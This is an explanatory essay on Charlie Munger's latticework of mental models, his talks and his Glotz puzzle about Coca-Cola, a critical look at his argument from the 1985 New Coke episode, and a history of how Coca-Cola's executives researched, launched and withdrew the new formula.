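# Charlie Munger's latticework of mental models and the New Coke case

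## What is Munger's latticework of mental models?

Charlie Munger (1924–2023) was an American lawyer, investor, and longtime vice chairman of Berkshire Hathaway, the holding company he built with Warren Buffett. In talks to students and professionals, he argued that good judgment comes from learning the main ideas of many academic subjects, linking them in memory, and using them together on practical problems. He called each idea a mental model and the linked set a latticework. He used "mental model" to mean an explicit general idea that a person uses to explain and predict particular cases. Psychologists also use the term more broadly for any internal representation of the world, including ones a person could never put into words.

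Compound interest is one of Munger's standard examples. In *Poor Charlie's Almanack*, the collection of his talks first published in 2005, he applies it to tax. If an investment grows by 15 percent a year for 30 years and gains are taxed at 35 percent, an investor who pays the tax once, at the end, earns about 13.3 percent a year after tax. An investor who pays it every year earns 15 × (1 − 0.35) = 9.75 percent. Compounded over 30 years, that modest difference means a dollar grows to roughly $43 for the investor who waits and $16 for the one who pays yearly. The calculation takes only high-school algebra, and the same idea applies to debts and pensions as well as shares.

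### Munger and his talks

Munger grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, and studied mathematics at the University of Michigan for two years before joining the Army Air Corps in the Second World War. The army trained him as a meteorologist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). He got into Harvard Law School without a bachelor's degree after a former dean of the school, a family friend, vouched for him, and he graduated near the top of his class in 1948. He practiced law in Los Angeles, met Buffett at an Omaha dinner party in 1959, and left law for investing in the 1960s.

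Munger taught himself most of his psychology and economics. At 74 he told his old law school classmates that he had never taken a course in either, or in chemistry or business. In Enterprising Investor's *Book Review* (2023), the reviewer found it hard to believe that Michigan, Caltech and Harvard had done nothing for his thinking. That doubt seems fair, because Munger credited his early physics and mathematics courses with showing him how to organize knowledge, a habit he then carried into softer subjects.

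Munger set out most of the idea in four talks. Munger (1994), in *A Lesson on Elementary, Worldly Wisdom*, promised business students at the University of Southern California (USC) a talk on picking stocks, but began with a long introduction to general thinking, which is where the latticework appears. Munger (1995), in *Charlie Munger on the Psychology of Human Misjudgment*, described 24 standard causes of bad judgment to a Harvard audience. (The date is the transcriber's guess, and it matches none of the three dates the *Almanack* lists for his talks on the subject.) At Stanford Law School in April 1996, he extended the USC argument and included more psychology. In April 1998, he told the 50th reunion of his Harvard Law class that professionals need more skills from outside their own fields. He discussed his best-known case, Coca-Cola's 1985 change of formula, mainly in a separate talk in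 July 1996.

### The claims inside the method

Munger delivered all this as one package. It holds several claims, though, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

Munger's most basic point is that facts become usable only when they hang on a theory. Students who memorize facts and repeat them, he said, "fail in school and in life". For example, when someone told Buffett about a new loom that would do twice the work of those in Berkshire's old textile business, Buffett replied that he hoped it would not work, because if it did he would close the mill. The loom was better, but mills that sell an identical product compete on price, so the savings go to customers and the owner who pays for the machine keeps nothing. For the only newspaper in a town, Munger added, the savings from better machinery would go straight to the owner's profit. An owner needs this piece of microeconomics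 to decide whether a better machine is worth buying.

Munger also held that the theory has to come from several disciplines, mainly because he thought people with only one or two models bend reality to fit them. He called this the man-with-a-hammer tendency, after the saying that to a man with only a hammer, every problem looks like a nail. His main example was B. F. Skinner, the Harvard psychologist who showed with rats and pigeons how strongly rewards shape behavior. Munger ranked those experiments among the best science in Harvard's history, but he thought Skinner then lost much of his reputation by trying to explain nearly everything with rewards.

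At the 1998 reunion, Munger argued for breadth almost algebraically. If A is a profession's own doctrine and B is the most useful ideas from other fields, someone with A plus B will usually do better than someone with A alone, so the only rational excuse for lacking B is that acquiring it is impractical. This argument assumes that the extra ideas do no harm, but a half-learned idea from another field can mislead as easily as it can help. Munger partly guarded against this by ranking the disciplines. He trusted mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering most, and he wanted people to prefer the most fundamental explanation available. He also held that anyone proposing a new principle that contradicted an established one first had to prove the established one wrong.

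At USC, Munger said that 80 or 90 models would provide about 90 percent of what a person needs to become worldly-wise, and that only a handful of those were very important. At Stanford, he told students to learn 100. In a 2007 address to law graduates, he said the really big ideas provided 95 percent of what a person needs. He gave no count or measurement to support any of these numbers. They make most sense as a claim that the useful core of each subject is small enough for a busy person to learn. He compared learning the models to playing the card game bridge, where a player who is a trick short has only six or so standard ways of finding another, but will play badly knowing just one or two.

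Munger's models were the main concepts of introductory university courses. Besides compound interest, he named the mathematics of probability that Pascal and Fermat worked out in their letters, backup systems from engineering, critical mass from physics, economies of scale, and social proof, which is people's tendency to think and do what they see others thinking and doing. A rough understanding of these concepts was enough. He told the USC students that he knew what a bell curve looked like and could estimate with it, but could not have carried the calculation to ten decimal places.

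Munger argued that knowing the ideas does little good unless a person uses them routinely. He compared using elementary probability to swinging a golf club, because the natural swing is poor and a player has to learn an unnatural grip and stick to it. His example of a full training program was pilot training. Pilots cover practically everything that matters in flying, practice it until they are fluent (even with two or three hazards at once), and learn to think about what they want to avoid as well as what they want to happen. They spend the most time on the skills whose failure would do the most damage. They also run checklists and return to the simulator so that rarely used skills do not decay. Munger wanted people to train their judgment in general the same way, with the models themselves as a checklist.

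The comparison is weak because a pilot's checklist covers one kind of machine, whereas 90 ideas from a dozen subjects have to work on problems that nobody specified in advance. Munger's method therefore requires a great deal of what psychologists call transfer, which is using something learned in one setting to solve a problem in a different one.

Munger also thought that very large results usually come from several causes acting in the same direction, and he called such a result a lollapalooza effect. One of his examples is an evacuation test by the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, which had to prove that a full load of passengers could leave a new airliner quickly. The company sent many old people down flimsy rubber chutes in a darkened hangar, from a cabin about 20 feet above a concrete floor. About 20 people suffered serious injuries, and the evacuation took too long to pass. The company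 repeated the test that afternoon and failed again, with about 20 more serious injuries, including a case of permanent paralysis.

Munger went down his list of psychological tendencies and found half a dozen at work. The company could not sell the plane until it passed. The government had demanded realism, staff deferred to authority, and nobody else in the hangar was objecting. People dislike dropping a plan they have already settled on. After the morning's failure, deprival super-reaction also played a part. This was Munger's term for the outsized anger people show when something they have, or almost have, is taken away. It resembles loss aversion, the finding that people usually give a loss more weight than an equal gain when making choices. Munger's idea is broader because it includes near misses, such as a slot machine stopping one symbol short of a prize.

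The diagnosis is plausible, but Munger made it after the event and from a list of 25 tendencies, which will nearly always contain one that fits. Anyone judging such explanations has to allow for hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was.

### Inversion and two-track analysis

Munger also taught a few ways of using the models. One was inversion, which means working backwards by asking what would cause failure and then avoiding it. He told the law graduates in 2007 that someone who wants to help India should ask what would hurt India most. He granted that this might seem logically the same as asking how to help, but argued that people often find the backward question easier to answer.

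Munger used two-track analysis for decisions that involved other people or his own possible errors. On one track, he worked out the factors that really govern the interests involved, "rationally considered", meaning who stands to gain and what the true probabilities are. On the other, he looked for psychological tendencies that might be distorting someone's judgment without that person noticing.

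Munger told a story at Stanford that fits the procedure, although he did not label it that way. Two sets of engineers had each recommended a course of action, and he distrusted both recommendations because each was very advantageous to the engineers making it. He also knew enough engineering to think that the proposals did not make sense. He overruled them and found a third engineer, whose solution he judged both safer and cheaper. He needed both tracks because advice from an interested party can still be correct, so he could not have known from suspicion alone that this advice was bad.

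### What Munger did not claim

The latticework requires experience as well as book learning. Munger told the USC students to arrange their experience, direct and vicarious, on the latticework, so without experience the models would have nothing to organize. At Harvard, he said his own system of psychology came "partly by casual reading, but largely from personal experience". He did oppose relying on personal experience alone. Other people have already made most of the common mistakes, and reading about them does less harm than repeating them.

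He also told people to stay within a circle of competence, the areas where their aptitude and work give them an edge. Hardly anyone can become the world's best tennis player, but Munger reckoned that two-thirds of his audience could become the best plumbing contractor in Bemidji, a small city in Minnesota, if they kept at it long enough. He and Buffett mostly stayed out of high technology for the same reason. When someone at Stanford asked him where Apple had gone wrong, he said he had no special competence to answer.

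This is a little inconsistent with the rest. Munger also told the 2007 law graduates that a broad thinker will frequently know better than a specialist how the specialty fits the problem at hand. At Stanford, he reconciled the two by saying that people should override experts whose judgment is obviously biased, but that people with nothing to add should trust the experts. The advice is sensible, but the hard part is telling those situations apart, and that depends on the judgment the method is supposed to improve.

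Munger also didn't promise that his approach would prevent mistakes. At USC, he admitted that he had ignored his own psychological principles several times in the previous two or three years, in important matters. At Stanford, he said that he and Buffett had no system for judging every investment correctly, only a way of finding an occasional easy decision.

### Explicit concepts and tacit expertise

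The central dispute about the latticework concerns tacit expertise, which Munger discussed only indirectly. Tacit expertise is skill gained by practice that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. For example, a veteran shopkeeper may sense that a customer is about to walk out but be unable to explain how they know. By contrast, anyone can state an explicit concept such as social proof in a sentence, write it on a checklist and teach it in an afternoon, but some people who learn it that way will never apply it well.

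Munger used "chauffeur knowledge" for fluent talk without real understanding, which a person who has memorized 90 models could easily have. He liked to illustrate it with an apocryphal story about the physicist Max Planck, whose chauffeur had heard his standard lecture so often that he could deliver it himself. The chauffeur did so in Munich while Planck sat in front wearing the chauffeur's hat. When a professor asked a very hard question, the chauffeur called it elementary and said he would let "my chauffeur" answer it, meaning Planck.

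Tacit expertise has its own weakness, because practice does not always teach the right lesson. Practice teaches most reliably in a high-validity environment, where the cues a person can see have stable links to what happens next. A golfer sees within seconds where the ball went, while an executive who changes a famous product may make that decision once in a career and may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

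In a skilled person the two kinds of knowledge mix, so it is hard to tell from one successful career which kind produced the success. Munger wanted people to practice explicit ideas until they used them automatically, at which point an onlooker could mistake the ideas for intuition. The editorial chapter on his method in the *Almanack* describes his investment analysis as ending in a "feel", which it attributes to both the analysis and a lifetime of recognizing patterns. People still disagree about how much the named, general ideas add. If Munger is right, able executives with long experience of a business will still make avoidable mistakes because they lack a few concepts from outside it. The opposing view is that their experience already contains most of what those concepts could offer, in a form better suited to the case, and that the concepts mainly help people explain a decision afterwards.

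## How does Munger argue from New Coke to multidisciplinary thinking?

Munger's main evidence that able executives make avoidable mistakes was New Coke, the reformulated cola that Coca-Cola launched in 1985 and retreated from within three months. Munger (1996) used the case in *Practical Thought about Practical Thought?* to argue that universities teach psychology badly and that people need to combine ideas from many subjects. He gave the talk to a private group on July 20, 1996, and presented it as an extension of his 1994 USC talk.

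Most of the talk concerns Coca-Cola's success. Munger first tried to derive the company's whole strategy from elementary ideas. He then turned to New Coke, where he thought the real executives missed something a bright college sophomore could have told them.

He began with five notions that he found useful for solving problems:

1. Decide the big, obvious questions first, because that simplifies the rest.
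2. Work out the numbers.
3. Think in reverse as well as forward.
4. Use the elementary ideas of every basic subject, and do this thinking yourself. Specialist advisers usually do harm through unconscious bias, he thought, rather than through dishonesty.
5. Expect lollapalooza effects only from combinations of causes. Doctors tamed tuberculosis, for example, by routinely giving three drugs together.

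### The $2 trillion puzzle

Munger then posed a puzzle set in Atlanta in 1884. A rich eccentric named Glotz will put $2 million into a new company that must forever sell non-alcoholic drinks under the name Coca-Cola. Glotz takes half the shares for his charitable foundation. The other half goes to whoever makes the most plausible case, in 15 minutes, that the company will be worth $2 trillion in 2034, even after paying out much of its earnings as dividends.

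The contestants know the main ideas taught in college courses in 1996 but nothing that happened after 1884. The *Almanack* text says the discoverers of those ideas also "come from dates before 1884", which is confusing because Pavlov did his conditioning experiments later. Farnam Street's *Practical Thought about Practical Thought*, an excerpt from the Munger biography *Damn Right!*, is clearer because it says the dates are "transposed back", so the contestants may use Pavlov's ideas as if he had lived earlier.

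Turning $2 million into $2 trillion is a millionfold increase, which takes growth of about 9.6 percent a year for 150 years on top of the dividends. Munger started from the other end and asked what the company would have to sell in 2034:

| Step | Assumption | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| All the water people drink | 8 billion people, 8 eight-ounce servings a day | 23.4 trillion servings |
| The new kind of drink | Coca-Cola and its imitators flavor a quarter of that water | 5.84 trillion servings |
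| The company's share | Half of the new market | 2.92 trillion servings |
| Profit | 4 cents a serving | About $117 billion |

$2 trillion is about 17 times those earnings, a multiple Munger considered easy to reach if the business was still growing well. He checked the 4 cents by working backwards. He expected the world's dollar purchasing power for drinks to grow at least 40-fold over the period, so 4 cents in 2034 corresponded to a tenth of a cent in 1884. A new company could easily beat that if everyone liked its product.

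The arithmetic is correct, but it only shows how big the task is. The result is proportional to each assumption, so a drink that made up an eighth of the water the world drinks, instead of a quarter, would earn half as much. Munger used the rest of the pitch to explain how one company could win those two market shares.

### Which subject supplies each step

Munger's first decisions required little theory. Nobody could build a $2 trillion company on a generic drink, so the company needed a strong, legally protected trademark. It also had to expand from Atlanta to the rest of the country and then abroad, so it needed a drink with universal appeal.

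Munger used introductory psychology to define the business as "creating and maintaining conditioned reflexes". The name and packaging are the stimulus, and buying and drinking are the response. Psychology textbooks describe two ways to build such a reflex, and he wanted to use both.

In operant conditioning, a reward makes a person more likely to repeat what they just did. Munger therefore wanted the drink to be as rewarding as possible, and he used biology to identify the rewards: calories, the lift from sugar and caffeine, cooling on a hot day, and the flavors and aromas that natural selection has disposed people to enjoy. He chose a cold drink because people have fewer other ways to cool down than to warm up, and because they need a lot of liquid when they are hot. Rival drinks can also condition customers, but only those who try them, so he wanted Coca-Cola on sale everywhere as quickly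 as possible.

In Pavlovian conditioning, a response to one thing spreads to another that regularly appears with it, as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell. Munger's company would spend heavily and permanently on advertising that showed the drink with things people already liked or admired. He also wanted an exotic name, a color like wine and bubbles like champagne, so that the drink would gain some of the appeal of expensive ones. Its flavor had to differ from every standard flavor, or some of the benefit would go to existing products. The company would therefore attach generations of advertising to one taste.

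Social proof means that each sale helps cause the next, and it also makes the drink seem more enjoyable. Munger compared the resulting growth to an autocatalytic reaction in chemistry, in which the product of the reaction speeds it up. He took the idea of advantages of scale from economics. A company that sells more can spread its advertising over more servings, so smaller rivals pay more for the same amount of conditioning. Economic reasoning also led him to insist that bottlers work as subcontractors, because a company that sold them syrup under perpetual contracts at a fixed price could never raise that price.

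Psychology, biology and economics supply causes in Munger's argument, but chemistry supplies only a comparison. Someone who had never heard of autocatalysis could compare the same growth to a snowball.

### Four things to avoid

Munger finished the pitch by inverting the problem. He named four things that the company had to avoid:

1. *Aftertaste.* Munger thought evolution had given people a cloying aftertaste to make them stop consuming. He wanted a flavor without it, so that a customer could drink container after container on a hot day.
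2. *Losing half the trademark.* If anyone ever sold a "Peppy Cola", it had to be this company.
3. *Envy.* The best protection was to deserve success, through good quality and reasonable prices.
4. *A huge and sudden change of flavor once the drink dominated its market.* This would be foolish even if the new flavor did better in blind taste tests.

The fourth is the New Coke case set in 1884, and Munger gave three reasons against changing the flavor. Customers would be so attached to the old flavor that a better one would gain the company little. Taking the old one away would anger them, a response he called deprival super-reaction. A competitor could then copy the old flavor and profit from both the anger and the attachment. This last reason seems to conflict with an earlier part of the pitch, where he said that rivals would eventually copy the flavor almost exactly and that it would not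 matter much. Both claims can hold if the original is still on sale in the earlier case, because a copy is worth far more when it is the only way to get the old taste.

The list also relies heavily on hindsight. The real Coca-Cola Company lost exclusive use of the word "cola", granted perpetual bottling franchises at fixed syrup prices, and changed its flavor. Munger's imaginary founder avoids exactly these errors. A student couldn't use freshman-level knowledge to single them out from the hundreds of other ways a drinks company can fail, but Munger already knew they had happened.

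Munger compared his plan with Coca-Cola's actual history. In 1896 the company had a net worth of less than $150,000 and almost no earnings, yet by 1996 it was worth about $125 billion. From there it needed to grow only 8 percent a year to reach $2 trillion by 2034, so he guessed that Glotz, who started earlier and with more money, would have reached that value well before then.

The exercise shows that a few elementary ideas can neatly organize a known history. That is enough to support Munger's complaint that most professors could not explain Coca-Cola's success "even in retrospect". His complaint that the executives should have seen the trouble with New Coke coming is harder to support, because they did not yet know the outcome.

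### The diagnosis of New Coke

Munger had first discussed the case at Harvard in 1995, where he called it "the extreme business case" of deprival super-reaction. Coca-Cola, he said, had spent most of a century persuading people that its trademark stood for intangible values, and people associated that trademark with a flavor. A manufacturer can improve a detergent, but flavor is a matter of taste, so the company could not credibly offer an improvement. Customers noticed only that it was taking something away, and people "do not react symmetrically to loss and gain".

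Munger also said that Pepsi had been within weeks of selling the old Coke in a Pepsi bottle, but he gave no source for this. He liked the men responsible, and Berkshire was by then Coca-Cola's largest shareholder. He called the chief executive, Roberto Goizueta, a "wonderful, smart guy". He also enjoyed president Donald Keough's joke that he must have been away on vacation, though Keough had taken part in every decision. According to *Why Coca Cola New Coke Flopped*, Goizueta called the change "the surest move ever made" at the launch.

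Munger's remark about detergent goes too far. In the 1996 puzzle, the founders search fanatically, by trial and error, for the flavor that gives the most pleasure, which makes sense only if some flavors are better than others. His view is more convincing as a point about timing. Before the advertising starts, a company can improve a flavor on its merits, but after a century, much of customers' enjoyment comes from the flavor's association with the brand. A blind taste test hides the label and so removes this association, which the company had spent the most to build. This is probably the best idea in Munger's diagnosis, and it explains how the new drink could win the tests and still fail.

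In the 1996 talk, Munger said that Coca-Cola's "brilliant and effective executives" would have seen the New Coke fiasco coming, and prevented it, if they had had a better grasp of basic psychology. Instead, he said, they had come close to destroying the most valuable trademark in the world. He put most of the blame on universities. He said they should have reacted as Boeing would if three of its new airplanes crashed in one week, but almost none did.

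He suspected two causes. Psychologists ran ingenious experiments but paid too little attention to what happens when several tendencies act together, and hardly anyone combined psychology with the rest of the curriculum. He compared the first problem to a physics with many experimenters like Michael Faraday but nobody like James Clerk Maxwell, who joined their results on electricity and magnetism into one theory. He was encouraged that the University of Chicago's economics department, which had won many Nobel prizes with models of rational people, had just hired Richard Thaler, an economist who studies irrational behavior.

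### The argument in numbered premises

Munger never set the argument out formally, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Elementary psychology implied that a large, sudden change in Coca-Cola's flavor would do great harm, whatever the blind tests showed.
2. Coca-Cola's executives were very able, and they had advisers from the best universities.
3. They changed the flavor anyway, and great harm nearly followed.
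4. So they did not understand elementary psychology well enough.
5. When people this able and this well advised lack something so basic, the fault lies in their education.
6. Their education failed because psychologists do not combine their own findings, and other subjects leave psychology out.
7. So education should teach synthesis, meaning the main ideas of psychology and other subjects used together.

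Premise 1 depends on what psychologists knew in 1985. Even if it is true, premise 4 does not follow from the first three, because people often act against ideas they know well. Munger said in 1995 that Coca-Cola had "armies" of brilliant specialists, including psychologists, so the company probably had access to the relevant idea. The executives may not have asked the psychologists, may have asked and heard no warning, or may have heard a warning and decided that the commercial case for the change was stronger.

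Munger's own list of tendencies includes a rival explanation, which he called Persian messenger syndrome. Punishing people who bring bad news teaches staff to keep quiet. He offered another explanation in a 1998 talk to foundation managers. General Motors had relied on elaborate consumer surveys when it decided to leave the fourth door off a truck meant to carry five people. Its competitors, Munger said, had simply watched five people get in and out of a car. He blamed the overconfidence that careful procedures can create. The same explanation would fit a company that trusted its taste tests too much, even if everyone there understood psychology.

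Each explanation implies a different remedy. A course can help executives who never learned the idea. Executives who learned it but did not think of it need practice or a checklist, and a company where nobody dares to speak up needs different management.

Munger could reply that he always asked for fluency, so an executive who knows an idea but fails to use it does not understand it well enough. This reply is fair to his method, but it means premise 4 has almost no content. The premise would then mean that the executives did not understand psychology well enough to avoid the fiasco, and the only evidence for that is that they did not avoid it.

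A blog post, *What Can Be Learned from 'Practical Thought About Practical Thought?'* (2014), reads the talk through the ideas of the philosopher Michael Oakeshott. Oakeshott held that the rules of any activity abridge what a skilled person knows, and that a learner also needs "a knowledge of how and when to apply the rules". He thought people could learn this by working alongside someone practiced. The blogger therefore values the talk as a look at Munger at work rather than as a set of instructions. This reading is sensible, but it weakens the talk's conclusion about education. If Oakeshott is right, a university could teach every idea in the pitch to Glotz and still produce executives who would approve New Coke.

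The case also supports breadth less than the talk suggests. Biology explains why people enjoy a cold, sweet, caffeinated drink, but New Coke was one too, so biology gives no reason to expect the anger. Apart from the point about a competitor copying the old flavor, Munger's diagnosis is entirely psychological. Goizueta was an engineer, so New Coke may well show the harm of lacking one important idea from outside one's own field, but it does not show that an executive also needs the main ideas of chemistry, physics and biology.

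The New Coke case is also not a clear example of several causes combining. Munger's diagnosis was that decades of advertising had conditioned customers to love a flavor, and that they reacted badly to losing it. He might count these as two tendencies, but they could also be one attachment seen before and after the loss. He later conceded that the tendencies on his list overlap and that he could have divided them differently. He thought this mattered only moderately, but it matters more for an argument that depends on how many tendencies were at work.

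Premises 5 and 6 have the least evidence. One bad decision at one company is weak evidence about what universities teach, especially since Munger credited the same executives, who had the same education, with "glorious success" in running the company. He also assumed that most professors could not have given his answer to Glotz, which he described as a belief rather than something he had checked. A proper test would compare people who had learned to combine ideas across subjects with similar people who had not.

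### Munger's later view

By 2006, Munger considered the talk a failure, though only as communication. In "Talk Four Revisited", a note he added to the *Almanack*, he said that almost nobody who heard it had understood it. Very intelligent people who admired him had since read the text slowly, twice, and also missed its message. None of them told him it was wrong, and they "were puzzled briefly, then moved on".

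This casts doubt on Munger's claim in the talk that creating a universally appealing drink was a fairly easy problem for anyone who had "stayed awake in all the freshman courses". If clever and sympathetic readers could not follow the solution with the text in front of them, combining the ideas is hard, even if each one is elementary. Munger could take that as a further reason to teach synthesis. But it also makes the executives' failure more excusable, because they had to combine the ideas themselves, under commercial pressure and without knowing the outcome.

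Munger blamed himself for attempting too much, and in particular for basing the demonstration on psychology that he said his audience did not know. For most listeners, he wrote, this was roughly like explaining difficult ideas "by simply defining those ideas as equivalent to themselves". He still thought the argument was logically sound, and he advised readers to try it again after finishing his psychology talk, the last in the book. When he rewrote that talk for the *Almanack*, he left New Coke out of the section on deprival and used labor disputes, gambling and auctions instead.

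The circularity in Munger's argument is a bigger problem than he acknowledged. He used his view of psychology to argue that New Coke was a foreseeable mistake, and he used New Coke to argue that educated people are ignorant of psychology. A listener who doubts his psychology has no reason to accept either conclusion. Only evidence from outside the talk can settle the matter, starting with what the executives knew before they made the decision.

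## What happened in 1985, and what did Coca-Cola's executives know?

On April 23, 1985, Coca-Cola announced that it was replacing the formula of its main drink. On July 11, 79 days later, it announced the return of the old one. In 1982 the company had asked people how they would react to a new formula, and some of the answers were worrying. The usual explanation, that the executives trusted taste tests and forgot to ask how customers would feel about losing the original, is therefore only partly true.

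### The shrinking lead over Pepsi

Coke's lead over Pepsi in the United States had shrunk for 15 straight years, according to *New Coke*, Coca-Cola's own account of the episode. At the end of 1984, Coke had 21.7 percent of the market and Pepsi had 18.8 percent, according to the New York Times' *When Was Coke Classic Come Back to Shelves* (1985). Time reported in July 1985 that each percentage point represented about $200 million in sales. Pepsi had pulled ahead in supermarkets in 1977, and Coke still led overall only because of soda fountains and vending machines, where customers usually have to take the cola on offer.

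Pepsi had also spent years advertising that its drink tasted better. In the "Pepsi Challenge" commercials, Coke drinkers tasted two unmarked colas, picked one, and learned that they had chosen Pepsi. Coca-Cola's executives showed no concern in public, but their own researchers ran blind tests and got the same result. So when the team developing diet Coke came across a sweeter formula in 1980, the executives decided to study it. The secret plan to change Coke's formula was called Project Kansas.

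The executives assumed that taste explained the lost sales, which was not obvious. Darrel Rhea, a market researcher, later argued that Coca-Cola had blamed the product for losses caused more by the youthful image Pepsi had been building since the 1960s. Thomas Oliver's 1986 history *The Real Coke, The Real Story* reports that Coca-Cola turned down Michael Jackson as a spokesman because he did not fit its "All-American" image, and that he went to Pepsi. Mother Jones' 2019 defense of the drink, *New Coke Didn’t Fail. It Was Murdered*, draws on Oliver's book.

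Roberto Goizueta, the chairman, had his own reasons to think a change would work. While running the company's Bahamas subsidiary earlier in his career, he had raised sales by slightly adjusting the drink's flavor. In 1982 he overruled old-timers who said diet Coke would devalue the company's most famous name, and diet Coke soon became the country's third-best-selling soft drink. In 1984 the company changed the sweetener in Tab, its older diet drink. The company received thousands of angry letters, but sales then stabilized, as Time's *Fiddling with the Real Thing* noted just after the launch of New Coke.

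This experience was relevant, but Goizueta drew the wrong lesson from it. The Bahamas is a tiny market, diet Coke took nothing away from anyone, and Tab never had a following like Coke's. But he had seen warnings prove wrong and complaints fade, so he would naturally have expected both to happen again.

### The taste tests

Between 1981 and 1984, Coca-Cola tested the new flavor on more than 190,000 people in 25 American and Canadian cities. The Times put the cost of the research at $4 million. These are the main results, with the Southern figures from Mother Jones and the rest from Time:

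| Comparison | New formula | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Against old Coke, unlabeled | 55% | 45% |
| Against old Coke, labeled | 61% | 39% |
| Against old Coke in the South, unlabeled | 52% | 48% |
| Against Pepsi, best reported result | 56% | 44% |

In the South, where Coca-Cola began, support for the new formula rose by nine points once tasters knew which drink was which.

These results are very unlikely to be due to chance. If all 190,000 people made the unlabeled comparison, the standard error on the 55 percent is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 190,000), or about a tenth of a percentage point. But the company asked tasters only which of two samples they liked better, while the executives had to decide whether to stop selling one of them. Nearly half the tasters preferred the drink that was about to be discontinued, and testing more people the same way would not have shown how much they would mind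 losing it.

After Coca-Cola brought back the original drink, Ira Herbert, the company's head of marketing, admitted to Time that it had not explained "graphically enough" that people who chose the new drink would never taste the original again. Secrecy was part of the reason, because asking people how they would feel about losing Coke forever would have more or less revealed the plan. Roy Stout, who ran the market research, kept the brand out of the tests so that it would not influence the results, and he did not want tasters telling their friends what Coca-Cola was testing, according to the American Marketing Association.

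### The angry minority

The 1982 survey came closer to the right question. Researchers showed 2,000 people in 10 cities mock advertisements for a new Coke and asked whether they would try it, switch to it, or be upset. According to The Branding Journal's *New Coke*, 10–12 percent of Coke drinkers said they would be unhappy. About half of those would eventually accept it and half would not. Some Pepsi drinkers were interested.

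On those figures, the change looked like a reasonable trade. Losing 5 or 6 percent of Coke's drinkers would reduce its market share by a little over one point, if they drank about as much as everyone else. Coke could make up for that by winning over one in 15 Pepsi drinkers. The most upset customers probably drank more Coke than average, so the actual loss would have been larger, but it still wouldn't have looked like a disaster.

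The company also held focus groups, small discussions led by a moderator, and these went much worse. Mark Pendergrast writes in his history of the company that the angry 10–12 percent put indirect pressure on the others in the room. People who might have accepted the new drink on their own turned against it when they heard someone else object.

The executives had conflicting evidence. The surveys seemed to show less hostility than the focus groups, and standard practice at the time gave surveys more weight. That practice has a sound basis, because a survey covers thousands of people who answer separately, while one loud person can ruin a focus group. The researchers treated the hostility as the opinion of a minority.

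Robert Schindler, a marketing scholar, later argued that Coca-Cola should have read its focus groups differently. Peer pressure makes a focus group a poor measure of what people privately think. But once Coca-Cola announced the change, people would discuss it with friends and hear about it on television, so the focus groups resembled conditions that summer more closely than the surveys did. The argument is probably right about New Coke. It would be more useful to a company facing the same choice today if someone had checked how often hostile focus groups precede a real revolt, since people forget the hostile groups that came before successful launches.

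### The options Coca-Cola turned down

Coca-Cola could have sold both versions, as it eventually did. The company considered launching the new flavor under another name, but Goizueta vetoed the idea because he thought it would confuse the market. Coca-Cola already sold regular, diet and caffeine-free versions, and was preparing to launch Cherry Coke.

The bottlers were another obstacle. They were mostly independent businesses that bought syrup from the company, mixed and packaged the drink, and delivered it to stores. They had already complained about the growing number of products, and some were suing the company over syrup prices. They also had practical reasons to object. When the company later adopted two colas, a Mississippi bottler said his plant could handle only one finished syrup at a time.

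A second cola would also have split Coke's sales. Coke led Pepsi by 2.9 points, so if about one in seven Coke drinkers had switched to the new product and nobody had left Pepsi, Pepsi would have become the best-selling single brand. The company's total sales would not have fallen, but its claim to be number one mattered to its advertising and its pride.

The executives also rejected changing the flavor gradually and in secret, because they feared that people would notice and exaggerate the difference. In 1998, the food-marketing researchers Joel Dubow and Nancy Childs tested mixtures of the two formulas and found that few tasters noticed gradual changes. Dubow concluded that the secret approach would have worked. He may be right that few drinkers would have tasted the difference, but a reporter who learned of the plan halfway through could have caused much the same uproar.

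### From launch to retreat

The executives expressed no doubt in public, but they were more nervous in private. President Donald Keough said he had never been as confident about a decision, according to *Why Coca Cola New Coke Flopped*. Yet a Project Kansas planning document, now on display at the company's museum in Atlanta, compares the launch to the Allied invasion of Normandy, which it calls a "bold and risky" roll of the dice. It also says that Winston Churchill spent two years trying to delay and divert the invasion, and someone has underlined his name by hand. According to Mother Jones, the planners always expected a small, vocal group of objectors.

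Goizueta announced the change in New York on April 23 and said that the old formula would stay in an Atlanta bank vault, never to be used again, as Time reported. He also insisted that the new containers carry the word "New". Pepsi declared in full-page newspaper advertisements that day that "the other guy blinked", and nearly every news story about the launch mentioned the advertisements, according to Fortune (2016). Within 24 hours, by Coca-Cola's count, 81 percent of Americans had heard about the change.

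The first results were good. Coke's sales in May were 8 percent higher than a year earlier, about double the normal growth rate, according to Time's *All Afizz Over the New Coke*. The company said 120 million Americans had tried the drink and 75 percent of them would buy it again. Its weekly telephone surveys of 900 people were favorable too. But some of the May sales were old Coke still on the shelves, and people must have bought much of the rest out of curiosity. Pepsi claimed a 14 percent rise for the same month, which Coca-Cola disputed because the figure covered all of Pepsi's soft drinks.

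Local taste tests had mixed results. New Coke won newspaper tests in Rochester, New York, and Anniston, Alabama, but at the Varsity, an Atlanta drive-in, 45 of 72 people with a preference chose the old formula, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. One old man there refused to taste New Coke, saying that the original hadn't needed fixing and that the company hadn't improved it.

Complaints kept coming, and by June the company's hotline was taking 1,500 calls a day, up from 400 before the change. A psychiatrist the company hired to listen in said many callers sounded as if they were discussing a death in the family. Still, Coca-Cola had more than 40 million American customers a day, so fewer than one in 25,000 of them were calling. The executives could not tell from the calls alone whether the callers represented the whole country or a tiny part of it, and they had learned from the Tab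 letters to wait.

Brian Dyson, who ran the American business, had better information from overnight reports on consumer reaction, which looked bad by late May. Some executives were already arguing for bringing back the old formula, but Dyson was still saying in public that the company would "stick with what we have done". George Mihaly, an outside market researcher, had asked managers about the change during an unrelated study, and every one of them disliked it. He told senior contacts at Coca-Cola, who apparently did nothing.

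The bottlers had mostly supported the change in April, and one had even threatened to sue if the company did not release the new drink, but they then turned against it. By June, friends and relatives were shunning some of them over the change. On June 23, several complained to executives at a private meeting in Atlanta. The June 20 survey convinced Dyson that anger was reaching a critical level, and he and Keough agreed to wait until July 8 to decide, after seeing how the drink sold over the Independence Day weekend. Sales were flat. Dyson heard from the bottlers again that Monday and judged that a clear majority wanted two colas. Keough and Goizueta agreed to bring the old one back as Coca-Cola Classic. The news broke on July 10, and the executives held their press conference the next day.

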